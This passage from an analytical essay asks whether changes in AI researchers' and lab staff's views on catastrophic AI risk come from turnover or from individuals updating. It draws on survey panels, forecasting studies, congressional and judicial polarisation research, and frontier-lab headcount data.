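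New employees started about 0.3 standard deviations below the firm's average fit and typically reached the average by the end of their first year. People who stayed kept adapting after that, though more slowly. The researchers compared each leaver with a colleague who had joined in the same month and stayed. People who were later dismissed had barely adapted from the start. People who later resigned had adapted as well as the stayers until about halfway through their time at the firm, then drifted away from their colleagues' style.

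An employee at the 5th percentile of cultural fit had a 46% chance of being dismissed within three years, about four times the chance of someone at the median. But newcomers who started with low fit and adapted quickly were less likely to be dismissed than those who started with high fit and did not adapt. The firm's head of personnel said that it put great emphasis on hiring for cultural fit, yet recruits' fit still varied widely when they arrived.

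Socialisation and attrition therefore pushed this firm in the same direction. In the formula for stayers, joiners and leavers, newcomers' adaptation after their first survey would count in the stayer term, and the dismissal of misfits would count in the leaver term. The later drift of the people who resigned would count in neither term if it came after their last survey.

Adopting colleagues' language is also much easier than adopting their beliefs. A programmer who joins an AI lab may be talking about "p(doom)" within a month even though her own estimate has not changed. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they observed behaviour rather than thought, although they expect that people who only pretend to fit in will find it tiring and eventually either change their minds or leave. The study also covers a single firm, and its analysis of the risk of leaving is based on 68 dismissals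 and 56 resignations.

### What growth does to a culture

In 1991 the sociologists Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll combined hiring, socialisation and exit in one computer simulation. Each simulated employee has a number between 0 and 1 showing how fully she has adopted the culture management wants. The organisation hires people whose starting numbers depend on how selective it is. Management and colleagues then influence each employee's number, and they influence newcomers more than veterans. Some employees leave, especially those with low numbers, and the cycle repeats. Harrison and Carroll's later *Culture and Demography in Organizations* applies a model with the same three parts to growth, decline and mergers. In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, they also made one person's influence on another depend on how similar the two are.

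The simulated cultures tended to settle into a steady state even though individuals kept arriving and leaving. A simpler calculation shows why, and how growth changes the result. Suppose a lab's culture pulls everyone towards a catastrophe estimate of 20%. Recruits arrive with an estimate of 10%, those who stay move half of the remaining distance towards 20% each year, and those who leave have estimates typical of the staff. The lab's average then settles at a level that depends on the share of staff who are new each year.

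| Joiners' share of staff after a year | Settled average | Stayers' yearly change | Joiner term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.7% | +1.7 | −1.7 |
| 40% | 14.3% | +2.9 | −2.9 |
| 60% | 12.5% | +3.8 | −3.8 |
| 80% | 11.1% | +4.4 | −4.4 |

The average in each row stays constant because each year's newcomers offset the change in views among existing staff. Faster hiring brings the average closer to the recruits' level, but it also increases the amount of updating, since more of the staff are new and their views have further to move. Staff could therefore be changing their minds all the time even at the lab whose average looks most settled to an outsider.

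Suppose that the lab in the 60% row, which doubles in size every year and loses a fifth of its staff, stops growing and only replaces the people who leave. Joiners fall to 20% of the staff. In the next year the average rises from 12.5% to 15%, and it then climbs towards 16.7%. The average rises because hiring has slowed, not because of an alarming discovery. The formula for that first year gives +3.75 points for stayers and −1.25 for joiners, which makes the rise appear to come from stayers becoming more worried, but they had moved by the same 3.75 points the year before, when the average did not change.

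### Legislators, judges and executives

Political scientists have done this kind of accounting for the US Congress, where membership is public and votes are on the record. Sean Theriault did so in a 2006 article on polarisation between the two parties, which The Democratic Strategist's *Poll Position* (2006) introduced to a general audience. He attributed about two-thirds of the growth in polarisation since the early 1970s to new members replacing old ones, and about one-third to members changing their positions while in office. The split was similar in the House and the Senate. The new members included many conservative Republicans who replaced moderate southern Democrats.

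A replacement of that kind changes both parties' averages. Suppose nine Democrats sit at −0.4 on a left-right scale and a tenth, a moderate, sits at 0, while all ten Republicans sit at +0.3. The party averages are −0.36 and +0.3, a gap of 0.66. If the moderate loses her seat to a Republican at +0.5, the Democratic average falls to −0.4 and the Republican average rises to about +0.32. The gap is now 0.72, although 19 of the 20 members are the same and vote as they did before. Bafumi and Herron (2010), in *Leapfrog Representation and Extremism*, combined a survey of voters with the voting records of two recent Congresses and found that members were more extreme than the people they represented. When a seat changed party, one relative extremist tended to replace another from the opposite side. A lab that replaces a powerful executive could likewise swing past the position most of its staff hold.

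Measuring change over a longer period also attributes more of it to replacement. *Replacement Effects and the Slow Cycle of Ideological Polarization* describes how the House parties moved apart, together and apart again between 1856 and 2006. No member serves for 150 years, so the stayer term disappears over that period even if every member changed her mind several times in office. Theriault's period was about thirty years, long enough for most of the seats to change hands.

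It is also unclear how much of the polarisation reflected changed beliefs. Theriault argued in a later book that almost all of the increase came from votes on procedure, which became more frequent and more partisan as members gave their leaders more power. A member who votes with her party on the rules for debating a tax bill may not have changed her view of the tax. In *A House Divided?*, Bateman, Clinton and Lapinski (2016) urge caution about using such votes to compare past and present policy positions, partly because Congress does not vote on the same questions in every period. Similar doubts would apply to a lab whose safety votes or public statements became more uniform after a reorganisation.

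By contrast, Lee Epstein, Andrew Martin, Kevin Quinn and Jeffrey Segal reported in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (2007) that almost every US Supreme Court justice who had served since the 1930s moved to the left or the right, and that some did both. Harry Blackmun, whom Richard Nixon appointed in 1970, began as a conservative and was among the Court's most liberal members when he retired in 1994.

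Justices serve for decades, which gives them time to drift, and they never face voters who chose them for their original views. A senator who moved as far as Blackmun might well have lost her next primary, and the change would then have appeared as replacement. The statistical methods also differ. The scores that researchers usually use for Congress allow each member to move only in a straight line over a career, while the scores for the Court allow a justice to change direction from year to year. This difference probably explains some of the contrast between settled legislators and drifting judges. Drift by individual justices also does not necessarily move the Court as a whole, because a justice who moves left can offset one who moves right.

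Company executives are a closer comparison for the people who run a lab. In *The Political Polarization of Corporate America*, Vyacheslav Fos, Elisabeth Kempf and Margarita Tsoutsoura matched the top executives of large American companies to voter registration records for 2008 to 2020. Executive teams became more partisan, partly because the share of Republicans grew and partly because executives increasingly worked alongside others of the same party. Executives who didn't share the majority party of their team were more likely to leave.

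This is the attrition Schneider described, occurring among the people with the highest influence weights. But party registration is a crude measure of opinion. An executive who turns against her party without changing her registration would look like a stayer with a constant view, and one who does re-register may have changed her mind long before. The results are good evidence that like-minded leaders gather in the same companies, but weaker evidence that leaders' opinions stay fixed.

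### Settled dispositions and active updating

Researchers who study the general public have asked more directly whether adults change their minds at all. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models of how a person answers the same question year after year:

active updating: answer = previous answer + new influences

settled dispositions: answer = fixed personal baseline + temporary influences

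Suppose a woman puts some risk at 10% in one survey and 20% in the next. If she is an active updater, the best guess for her third answer is 20%, because her second answer reflects a lasting change in her view. If she has a settled disposition, the best guess is 15%, the average of the two, because both answers are equally good evidence of a baseline that hasn't changed. Under either model, a person's answers can differ greatly from one survey to the next, and the models differ only on whether the changes last.

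Kiley and Vaisey used the General Social Survey, which put the same questions to the same American adults three times over four years. There were three such panels between 2006 and 2014. For each of 183 items they estimated

third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here β measures how predictable people are, and φ measures how much more informative the second answer is than the first. A φ of 0.5 indicates settled dispositions, and a φ near 1 indicates that changes last. There was no evidence of updating for 75 of the items, about 40%. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

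One of their examples is whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two surveys. If all 257 had settled views, about half of them, or 129, should have repeated their second answer in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, made a lasting change. The number should probably be about twice that. If 37 people had made a lasting change and half of the other 220 happened to repeat their second answer, the total would be 147. Those 37 people are still only 1.6% of the sample, so the corrected figure doesn't support the idea that adults often change their minds about abortion.

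The exceptions matter more for a lab. All six items on gay rights showed individuals updating their views, in years when Barack Obama and other leading politicians came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted a great deal, but individuals showed little lasting change, so Kiley and Vaisey attribute the shift mainly to the replacement of older generations. Consistent with the gay rights results, Kranjac and Wagmiller found that change within generations contributed more than replacement to acceptance of same-sex relations. On several other subjects, including general political views, lasting change had stopped by the age of 30.

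The highest φ was for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. For this question, φ was 0.95 in the panel that began under George W. Bush and continued under Obama, but 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within Obama's presidency. The wording was the same, but during the earlier panel the question came to refer to a different president. Similarly, a question about the danger of "our most capable model" refers to a different model once a lab trains a more capable one.

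Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that their test can miss a lasting change of opinion that everyone shares. This would be a serious limitation in a lab. Suppose three researchers put the risk at 5%, 10% and 15%, then all raise their estimates by 10 points after an alarming experiment and keep them there. Their first answers would predict their third answers exactly as well as their second answers would, because the constant in the equation absorbs the shared rise. φ would therefore show no sign of updating, even though all three had changed their minds for good.

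### Whether people change, and how much

Four years may also be too short a period. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used panels that ran for up to 36 years and tested a model in which each person's answers could move steadily up or down at their own rate. This model fitted best for 297 of 428 questions, while a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112. These counts overstate the evidence against settled dispositions, because the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

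Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argue that the two sides had been asking whether people change, when they should have asked how much. With enough respondents and enough years, researchers will find some change on almost anything. Edelmann and colleagues instead divided the lasting variation in people's answers into stable differences between people and change within people during the panel. Their measure is

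ω = change within people ÷ (change within people + stable differences between people)

Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, the median ω was 0.094 and the highest was 0.26. The items with the highest ω mostly concerned things that had themselves changed, such as a particular government or the respondent's finances. The earlier test had classified both confidence in the press and confidence in religious leaders as cases of updating, but ω was 0.164 for the press and only 0.049 for religious leaders.

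These numbers describe differences between people, not the share of social change that comes from people changing their minds. Suppose that the staff of a lab have estimates with a standard deviation of 10 points, nobody joins or leaves, and everyone becomes 5 points more worried between two surveys. The variance between people is 100. The variance within people is 6.25, because each person is 2.5 points below their own average in the first survey and 2.5 points above it in the second. ω is therefore 6.25 ÷ 106.25, or about 6%, which is below the median that Edelmann and colleagues found. Yet updating accounts for all of the change in the lab's average, because everyone's estimate rose by the same amount and the differences between people stayed the same.

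The survey evidence shows that lasting changes in individuals' views are usually small. Where many members of a group are new, this makes it harder for changed minds to contribute as much as replacement to a shift in the group's average view, though the evidence does not show that replacement must drive such shifts.

### Which of these cases a fast-growing lab resembles

Replacement should explain most of a shift in views when turnover is high, when newcomers differ sharply from existing members, and when the question is an old one on which adults have made up their minds. Updating should explain most of it when membership is stable or the period is short, and when people learn something new and relevant. A frontier lab that hires quickly while its models improve meets some of the conditions for each, and there are two reasonable ways to read the evidence.

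On one reading, a lab's views shift mainly through hiring. If employees' estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average change Lersch found would amount to about 1 point in ten years. If a lab doubles every year and loses a fifth of its staff, and its recruits are 10 points more worried than the stayers, its average estimate would rise by 6 points in a year. People who care about extinction may be drawn to labs that talk about it, and people who find such talk embarrassing may leave, as the politically isolated executives did. Most researchers at a lab are graduates, and education may make their views firmer still. Edelmann and colleagues found that change within people mattered less among college graduates than among everyone else for more than 80% of the General Social Survey items.

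The other reading is that nearly all of this evidence comes from subjects unlike AI risk. Few Americans learned anything about abortion between 2006 and 2014 that they could not have known before. A researcher who watches a new model do something she thought was ten years away is more like the voter who has a new president to judge. The email study also suggests that newcomers quickly adapt to their colleagues, at least outwardly, and a lab that doubles in size every year has many newcomers. On this view, rates of change in national surveys are low because little happened to most respondents, so the surveys are a poor guide to people who see surprising results at work every month.

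Changed minds are a more convincing explanation for sudden shifts, and turnover for gradual ones, because turnover takes time to move an average. If an experiment made all the stayers 5 points more worried, a month's joiners at the lab that doubles every year would have to be roughly 68 points more worried than the stayers to have the same effect. A year's joiners would have to be just over 8 points more worried.

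The effect of hiring also depends on who has seen the evidence. If the lab publishes the experiment, applicants can read about it and may arrive with estimates that have already risen by 5 points, in which case hiring them would not change the average. If the lab keeps the experiment secret, new recruits will be less worried than the stayers until someone tells them about it, and fast hiring will make the average understate the stayers' alarm.

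## AI researchers and forecasters asked the same question twice

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has sent monthly surveys about AI to a standing panel of experts. The aim, set out in the institute's white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), is to record what the experts believe, in numbers, and why. The panel, known as LEAP, is due to run for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

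LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 industry professionals. It also includes answers from 58 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, and 1,022 members of the public. About a fifth of the experts work in industry, and probably only some of those work at frontier labs.

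In April and May 2026, in Wave 8, the institute repeated a question from Wave 1 for the first time. The question is how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-level scale that Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Credit cards are at Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. Each panellist divides 100% among the levels, which gives that person's average, or expected, level.

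The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves. After nine months, 74% gave a forecast within one level of their earlier one, 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Turnover cannot explain these increases, because the same people answered both times. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

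Some of the 74% may have changed their views. A panellist who moves 30 percentage points of probability from electricity to the rise of humans has changed her mind a great deal, but her expected level rises by only 0.6.

The large moves don't show much of a trend. About 40 people moved up by more than a level, and about 29 moved down by more than a level. If large moves were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur more than one time in five. The levels people thought most likely are better evidence of a general rise. The share of experts who chose Level 8 rose from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice rose from Level 7 to Level 8.

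Superforecasters may have revised their forecasts more because their earlier ones were further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. But the public in LEAP barely changed its forecasts, so past underestimates cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps superforecasters, unlike most people, check their old forecasts against the news.

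### Impact and danger

Silver's scale measures how much AI will change society, for better or worse, so a cure for most cancers or an engineered pandemic could put AI at a high level. In the same wave, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. Superforecasters, whose expected impact rose most, were also the most optimistic group, and the rise of 0.20 among experts does not show whether they became more afraid.

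A few weeks later, in Wave 9, the institute asked about the risk of a catastrophe, which it defined as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates for an AI-related catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by then. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the estimates that assume neither scenario.

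| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimate depends heavily on how severe an event must be to count. The median expert also gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, 31 times the estimate for a catastrophe by the same date. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk uses about the same number of deaths.

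Separate risk estimates for slow and rapid progress would help explain any later change in a panellist's overall estimate. Suppose a panellist thinks only these two worlds are possible, and puts the risk by 2100 at 2% in the slow one and 10% in the rapid one. If she raises her probability of rapid progress from 25% to 60%, her overall estimate rises from 4.0% to 6.8%. She has become more worried without changing her estimate of the risk in either world. Staff at a lab who see their models improve faster than they expected could become more worried in the same way.

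So far, these estimates are only a baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next wave, which covered benefits such as longer lives and did not repeat the catastrophe question. The institute's posts on Waves 8, 9 and 10 also give only a combined figure for all experts. To measure whether industry members have become more or less worried, the institute would have to ask the question again and report industry members' answers separately.

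Some of LEAP's questions would measure changes of mind poorly even if the institute repeated them. In Wave 8, it asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. A computer scientist could raise her answer because she expects other panellists to lower their standards, without changing her own view of the technology.

### The researchers of 2016, asked again in 2019

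At least one study before LEAP also returned to AI experts who had been surveyed earlier. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, led a survey of machine learning researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports on a 2019 survey that contacted all 352 respondents again. Of these, 84 (24%) replied, and 49 of the forecasts could be matched to the same person's 2016 answer. The 2019 survey also included a fresh sample of researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2018. The table gives the year by which each group saw a 50% chance of AI that can do human work at least as well as people.

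| Group | Asked in 2016 | Asked in 2019 | Years away in 2016 | Years away in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different sample each time | 2058 | 2060 | 42 | 41 |
| The same 49 people | 2062 | 2076 | 46 | 57 |

The data are too weak to show that turnover hid a change of mind among AI researchers, though they seem to fit that pattern. Researchers who had been in the field since 2016 apparently lengthened their forecasts by 14 years, while more optimistic newcomers kept the field's average almost unchanged.

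The change among the 49 was not statistically significant, so it could easily be chance. About three of the 14 years would have appeared even if nobody had reconsidered, because respondents gave their forecasts in years from the date of the survey. If a researcher answered "46 years" in both 2016 and 2019, the forecast would have moved from 2062 to 2065.

The two groups in 2019 also answered different questions. Zhang and colleagues gave the 49 the wording from 2016, under which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked the fresh sample about machines that together outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This standard is easier to meet and doesn't require the machines to be cheaper, so it should produce earlier dates. If the new wording made people's answers ten years earlier, the fresh sample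 would have said about 2070 to the old question, and most of the contrast with the 49 would disappear. Nobody knows how large this effect is, because Zhang and colleagues did not give both wordings to the same kind of sample.

Small changes in a question can greatly change the answers. Half of the respondents gave the year by which the probability would reach 50%, and the others gave the probability for a particular year. In a regression on the fresh sample, people who chose a year gave timelines about 43% shorter. (Zhang and colleagues report 57%, apparently because they read a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale as a percentage.) They were therefore right to compare the 49 respondents only with their own earlier answers to the same version.

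The people who answered the second survey may also have differed from those who did not. Of those who answered, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not, and researchers educated in Asia tend to expect advanced AI sooner. When Zhang and colleagues considered all the background characteristics together, none significantly predicted who would reply, but the two groups could still have differed in their opinions. If people who had become disillusioned with AI were more willing to answer a second survey, the 49 who replied would show a larger shift than the other 303 would have.

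The 49 also don't exactly match the stayers in the earlier formula. Some may have stopped publishing at the leading conferences by 2018, which would make them leavers whose later views were still recorded. And the fresh sample may include people who were already established researchers in 2016. The study wasn't designed to show who belonged to the field at each date.

The forecasts for particular achievements are easier to interpret. In 2016, respondents estimated when a top lab would be able to reach each milestone if it tried. In 2019, the new sample estimated when someone would actually reach it and announce it. That can't happen any sooner, so the new wording would have pushed the dates later. But forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier. The date for an AI that writes a *New York Times* bestseller went from 2059 to 2034. Researchers as a group had therefore probably become more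 optimistic about these tasks. It's still unclear whether individuals had changed their minds, because the two samples were made up of different people.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how likely it was that such AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" in the long run. The median answer was 2%. They combined the new sample with the people they had contacted again, so their analysis does not show whether any individual's estimate rose or fell.

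### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace repeated her survey in 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 738 researchers took part in summer 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. The year by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, between 2016 and 2022.

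These surveys are repeated cross-sections. AI Impacts invites people who published at leading venues in the previous year, so a student with her first paper enters the pool and a professor who has moved into management drops out. Some of the 13-year shift may therefore reflect a change in who was publishing.

The survey expanded from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023, but this probably matters little, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues had similar opinions to authors from the old ones. Changes in who publishes at each venue are harder to rule out. In all three surveys, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform humans sooner than those with first degrees from North America did. If the share of authors with first degrees from Asia rose, the forecast date would move earlier even if no individual changed their view. Kitagawa's method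 could remove this effect.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys were about 15 months apart, which suggests that much of the change came from people changing their minds. If half of the 2023 respondents were new to the pool and everyone else still said 2060, the newcomers would have had to say 2034, 26 years sooner than their colleagues, treating the combined forecast as a simple average. If 80% were new, they would still have had to say about 2044. The forecast also hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, despite six years of turnover. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and it seems more likely that established researchers and newcomers both reacted to it and to the models that followed. However, the surveys cannot show how much of the 13-year shift came from each group.

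The method of combining forecasts also matters when the changes are small. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, took medians of the curves, and put the 2016 forecast at 2058. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves and put it at 2061. This three-year difference, from the same answers, is larger than the two-year shift between the 2016 and 2019 samples.

Estimates of danger changed much less than timelines did. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, writes that the median estimate for human extinction or something similarly bad has been at least 5% in every AI Impacts survey, on every version of the question. In 2023 the medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median could stay the same even if many researchers changed their estimates. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers say 1%, 40 say 5% and 30 say 20%. If 15 of those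 at 1% then move to 5%, and 15 of those at 5% move to 20%, the median is still 5%, though 30 people have become more worried and the mean has risen from 8.3% to 11.2%.

In 2023 about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the survey. Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to respond. Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had given little or no thought to the social impact of superhuman machines also had a median of 5%. This is a good answer to doubts about the level of worry in a single year. Response bias would distort the change between surveys only if it differed from year to year, but it might have. After a year of headlines about extinction, worried researchers may have been more likely than before to open an email about "the future of AI progress".

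AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon". The results will only add another cross-section unless AI Impacts matches the answers of people who responded more than once. Matching may be possible because AI Impacts writes to authors individually and many of them publish every year. Even a few hundred matched answers from before and after ChatGPT would be better evidence about whether people changed their minds than several thousand answers from new respondents.

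Surveys by other teams cannot show whether researchers changed their minds, because they ask different questions. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey of the previous autumn, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, had given advanced AI at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Both results can be right, since someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which they can already see. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on another survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Because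 the questions differed, the three results do not show that alarm fell and then rose.

O'Donovan and colleagues object more generally to asking researchers for probabilities, because a single number hides how uncertain they are and how much they disagree about which risks matter. The objection has merit, especially against headlines that quote only a median. But open answers are even harder to compare over time, since the analyst has to decide how to classify them. With probabilities, the analyst can at least compare a researcher's answer this year with her answer last year.

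### Trying to change people's minds

LEAP and the 2019 survey tracked people's views over time. Other researchers have deliberately tried to change people's views and measured the result, which rules out turnover as an explanation and leaves little time for outside events to affect the answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger AI poses this century. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The groups worked together to find the questions about the near future whose answers would most change their minds, but neither moved substantially towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best of these questions to narrow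 the gap by only about one percentage point.

If people like these worked at a lab, replacing one sceptic with one concerned expert would change the lab's average view more than months of argument between them. The participants were an extreme case, because the institute chose them because they disagreed, and most had probably heard the main arguments before. An outsider also can't assume that the experts were better informed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored an earlier group of 169 experts and superforecasters on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

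People who know less about the subject change their views more easily. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard presenting the case that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 audience members estimated the risk before and after the event. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

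The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the shift look larger than it was. The size of the shift depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
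| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row reflects two people lowering their estimates, so it is not evidence that experts found the counterarguments stronger. The pattern in the other rows is more convincing, and we would expect it if people who have followed the debate for years had already taken the usual arguments into account. Most safety staff at a frontier lab probably belong in the bottom two rows. A new argument would have to be unusually good to change their minds, though a new experimental result might have more effect.

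The study has several weaknesses. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, and people who had just listened to him for an hour may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when someone who had just learned a lot might have rated her earlier knowledge lower. They also did not survey the audience again, so they could not tell whether someone who went from 50% to 70% that evening had, in Kiley and Vaisey's terms, updated for good or soon returned to 50%.

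The Delphi method is slower and gives people time and anonymity. Experts rate a risk privately, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts. It ran for three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The experts judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic results. A lab could use the same method to learn how much its staff change their ratings after reading their colleagues' reasons, without anyone knowing which view is the chief executive's.

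At Harvard, the makeup of the audience affected its estimates far more than the talk did. The audience's mean estimate was 50.5% before Soares spoke, while the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a mean of 16.2%. That gap of 34 points is more than five times as large as the shift during the event. Some of it must come from the wording, since the Harvard question assumed that nobody would restrain the companies, and some from the two and a half years between the surveys. But people who attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not a random sample, and neither are people who apply to work at a company that warns about extinction.

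## What public records show about staff and risk views at frontier labs

Public records show much more about who works at frontier labs than about what those people believe. Company filings give headcounts, and LinkedIn profiles show roughly when people arrived and left. To learn what staff believe, outsiders have to rely on open letters, resignations, interviews and a few published estimates.

### How much of the staff is new

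Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its IPO filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The earlier figure is close to the 950 that Dario Amodei gave in November 2024, according to Contrary Research. At least 4,360 of the 5,300 employees, or 82%, had therefore joined in the previous 21 months, and more if any of the original 940 had left.

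The table adds 2023 counts from Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* and LinkedIn totals from July 2026. The researcher Andrew Trask collected the LinkedIn totals, and Mowshowitz quotes them in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 |
| Later in 2023 | 300 | 770 |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | no figure |
| July 2026 (LinkedIn) | 5,567 | 10,473 |
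| 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | no figure |

Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, Anthropic doubled in size about every eight months, faster than the imaginary lab in the earlier examples, which doubled every year.

The LinkedIn totals are probably too high, because former staff can be slow to update their profiles and contractors may list the lab as their employer. Anthropic's July total was 5% above the number in its filing two months later, even though the company was still hiring. The error may be larger for OpenAI. It planned to roughly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*, yet LinkedIn already showed over 10,000 in July. On either figure, at least 90% of OpenAI's staff have joined since the 2023 count of 770. If it doubles its staff as planned, at least half of those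 working there at the end of 2026 will have joined since it made the plan. For Google DeepMind, Trask found 10,219 people on LinkedIn, but a single count can't show how many are new.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. This is an investor's estimate and has the same weaknesses as LinkedIn data. If 80% of Anthropic's 940 employees from 2024 also stayed, people hired since then make up about 86% of the company.

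These figures show how easily hiring could have hidden a change of mind, though none of them measures beliefs about catastrophe. If all 940 of Anthropic's earlier employees had stayed and raised their risk estimates by 10 points, newcomers with estimates only about 2 points below the old average would have kept the overall average unchanged.

### Whom Anthropic hires and keeps

Anthropic seems to choose recruits partly for their commitment to its mission. Fortune (2026) quotes a job candidate's post on Blind, an anonymous workplace site. The candidate told the company that they would not be happy if its stock fell to zero, but wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. Asking candidates about this should favour people who care more about the mission than about money, as well as people who can guess what the interviewer wants to hear.

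According to Contrary Research, Amodei said in 2024 that Anthropic had also focused on hiring senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast. A physicist hired for learning fast may hold any view about extinction. Anthropic's staff now also include account executives, recruiters and others in commercial jobs, who may have thought about extinction much less than its first employees did.

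According to Fortune, Amodei has worried that large financial rewards will make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* asked whether newly rich staff would leave.

It is hard to predict which way such departures would move the average view. People who came for the money can leave once they have it, which would make the remaining staff more committed to the mission and perhaps more worried. But people who came because they feared AI might also leave, using their new wealth to fund safety research elsewhere. Recruits will also differ if they are joining a trillion-dollar public company instead of a start-up. A count of resignations would not show which of these effects was larger.

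### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The best public evidence on what lab employees think is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that many of them signed on 28 July 2026. It says that AI could help create a much better future, but warns of "a real risk" that automated AI research will move faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It adds that companies and countries may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any of them from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

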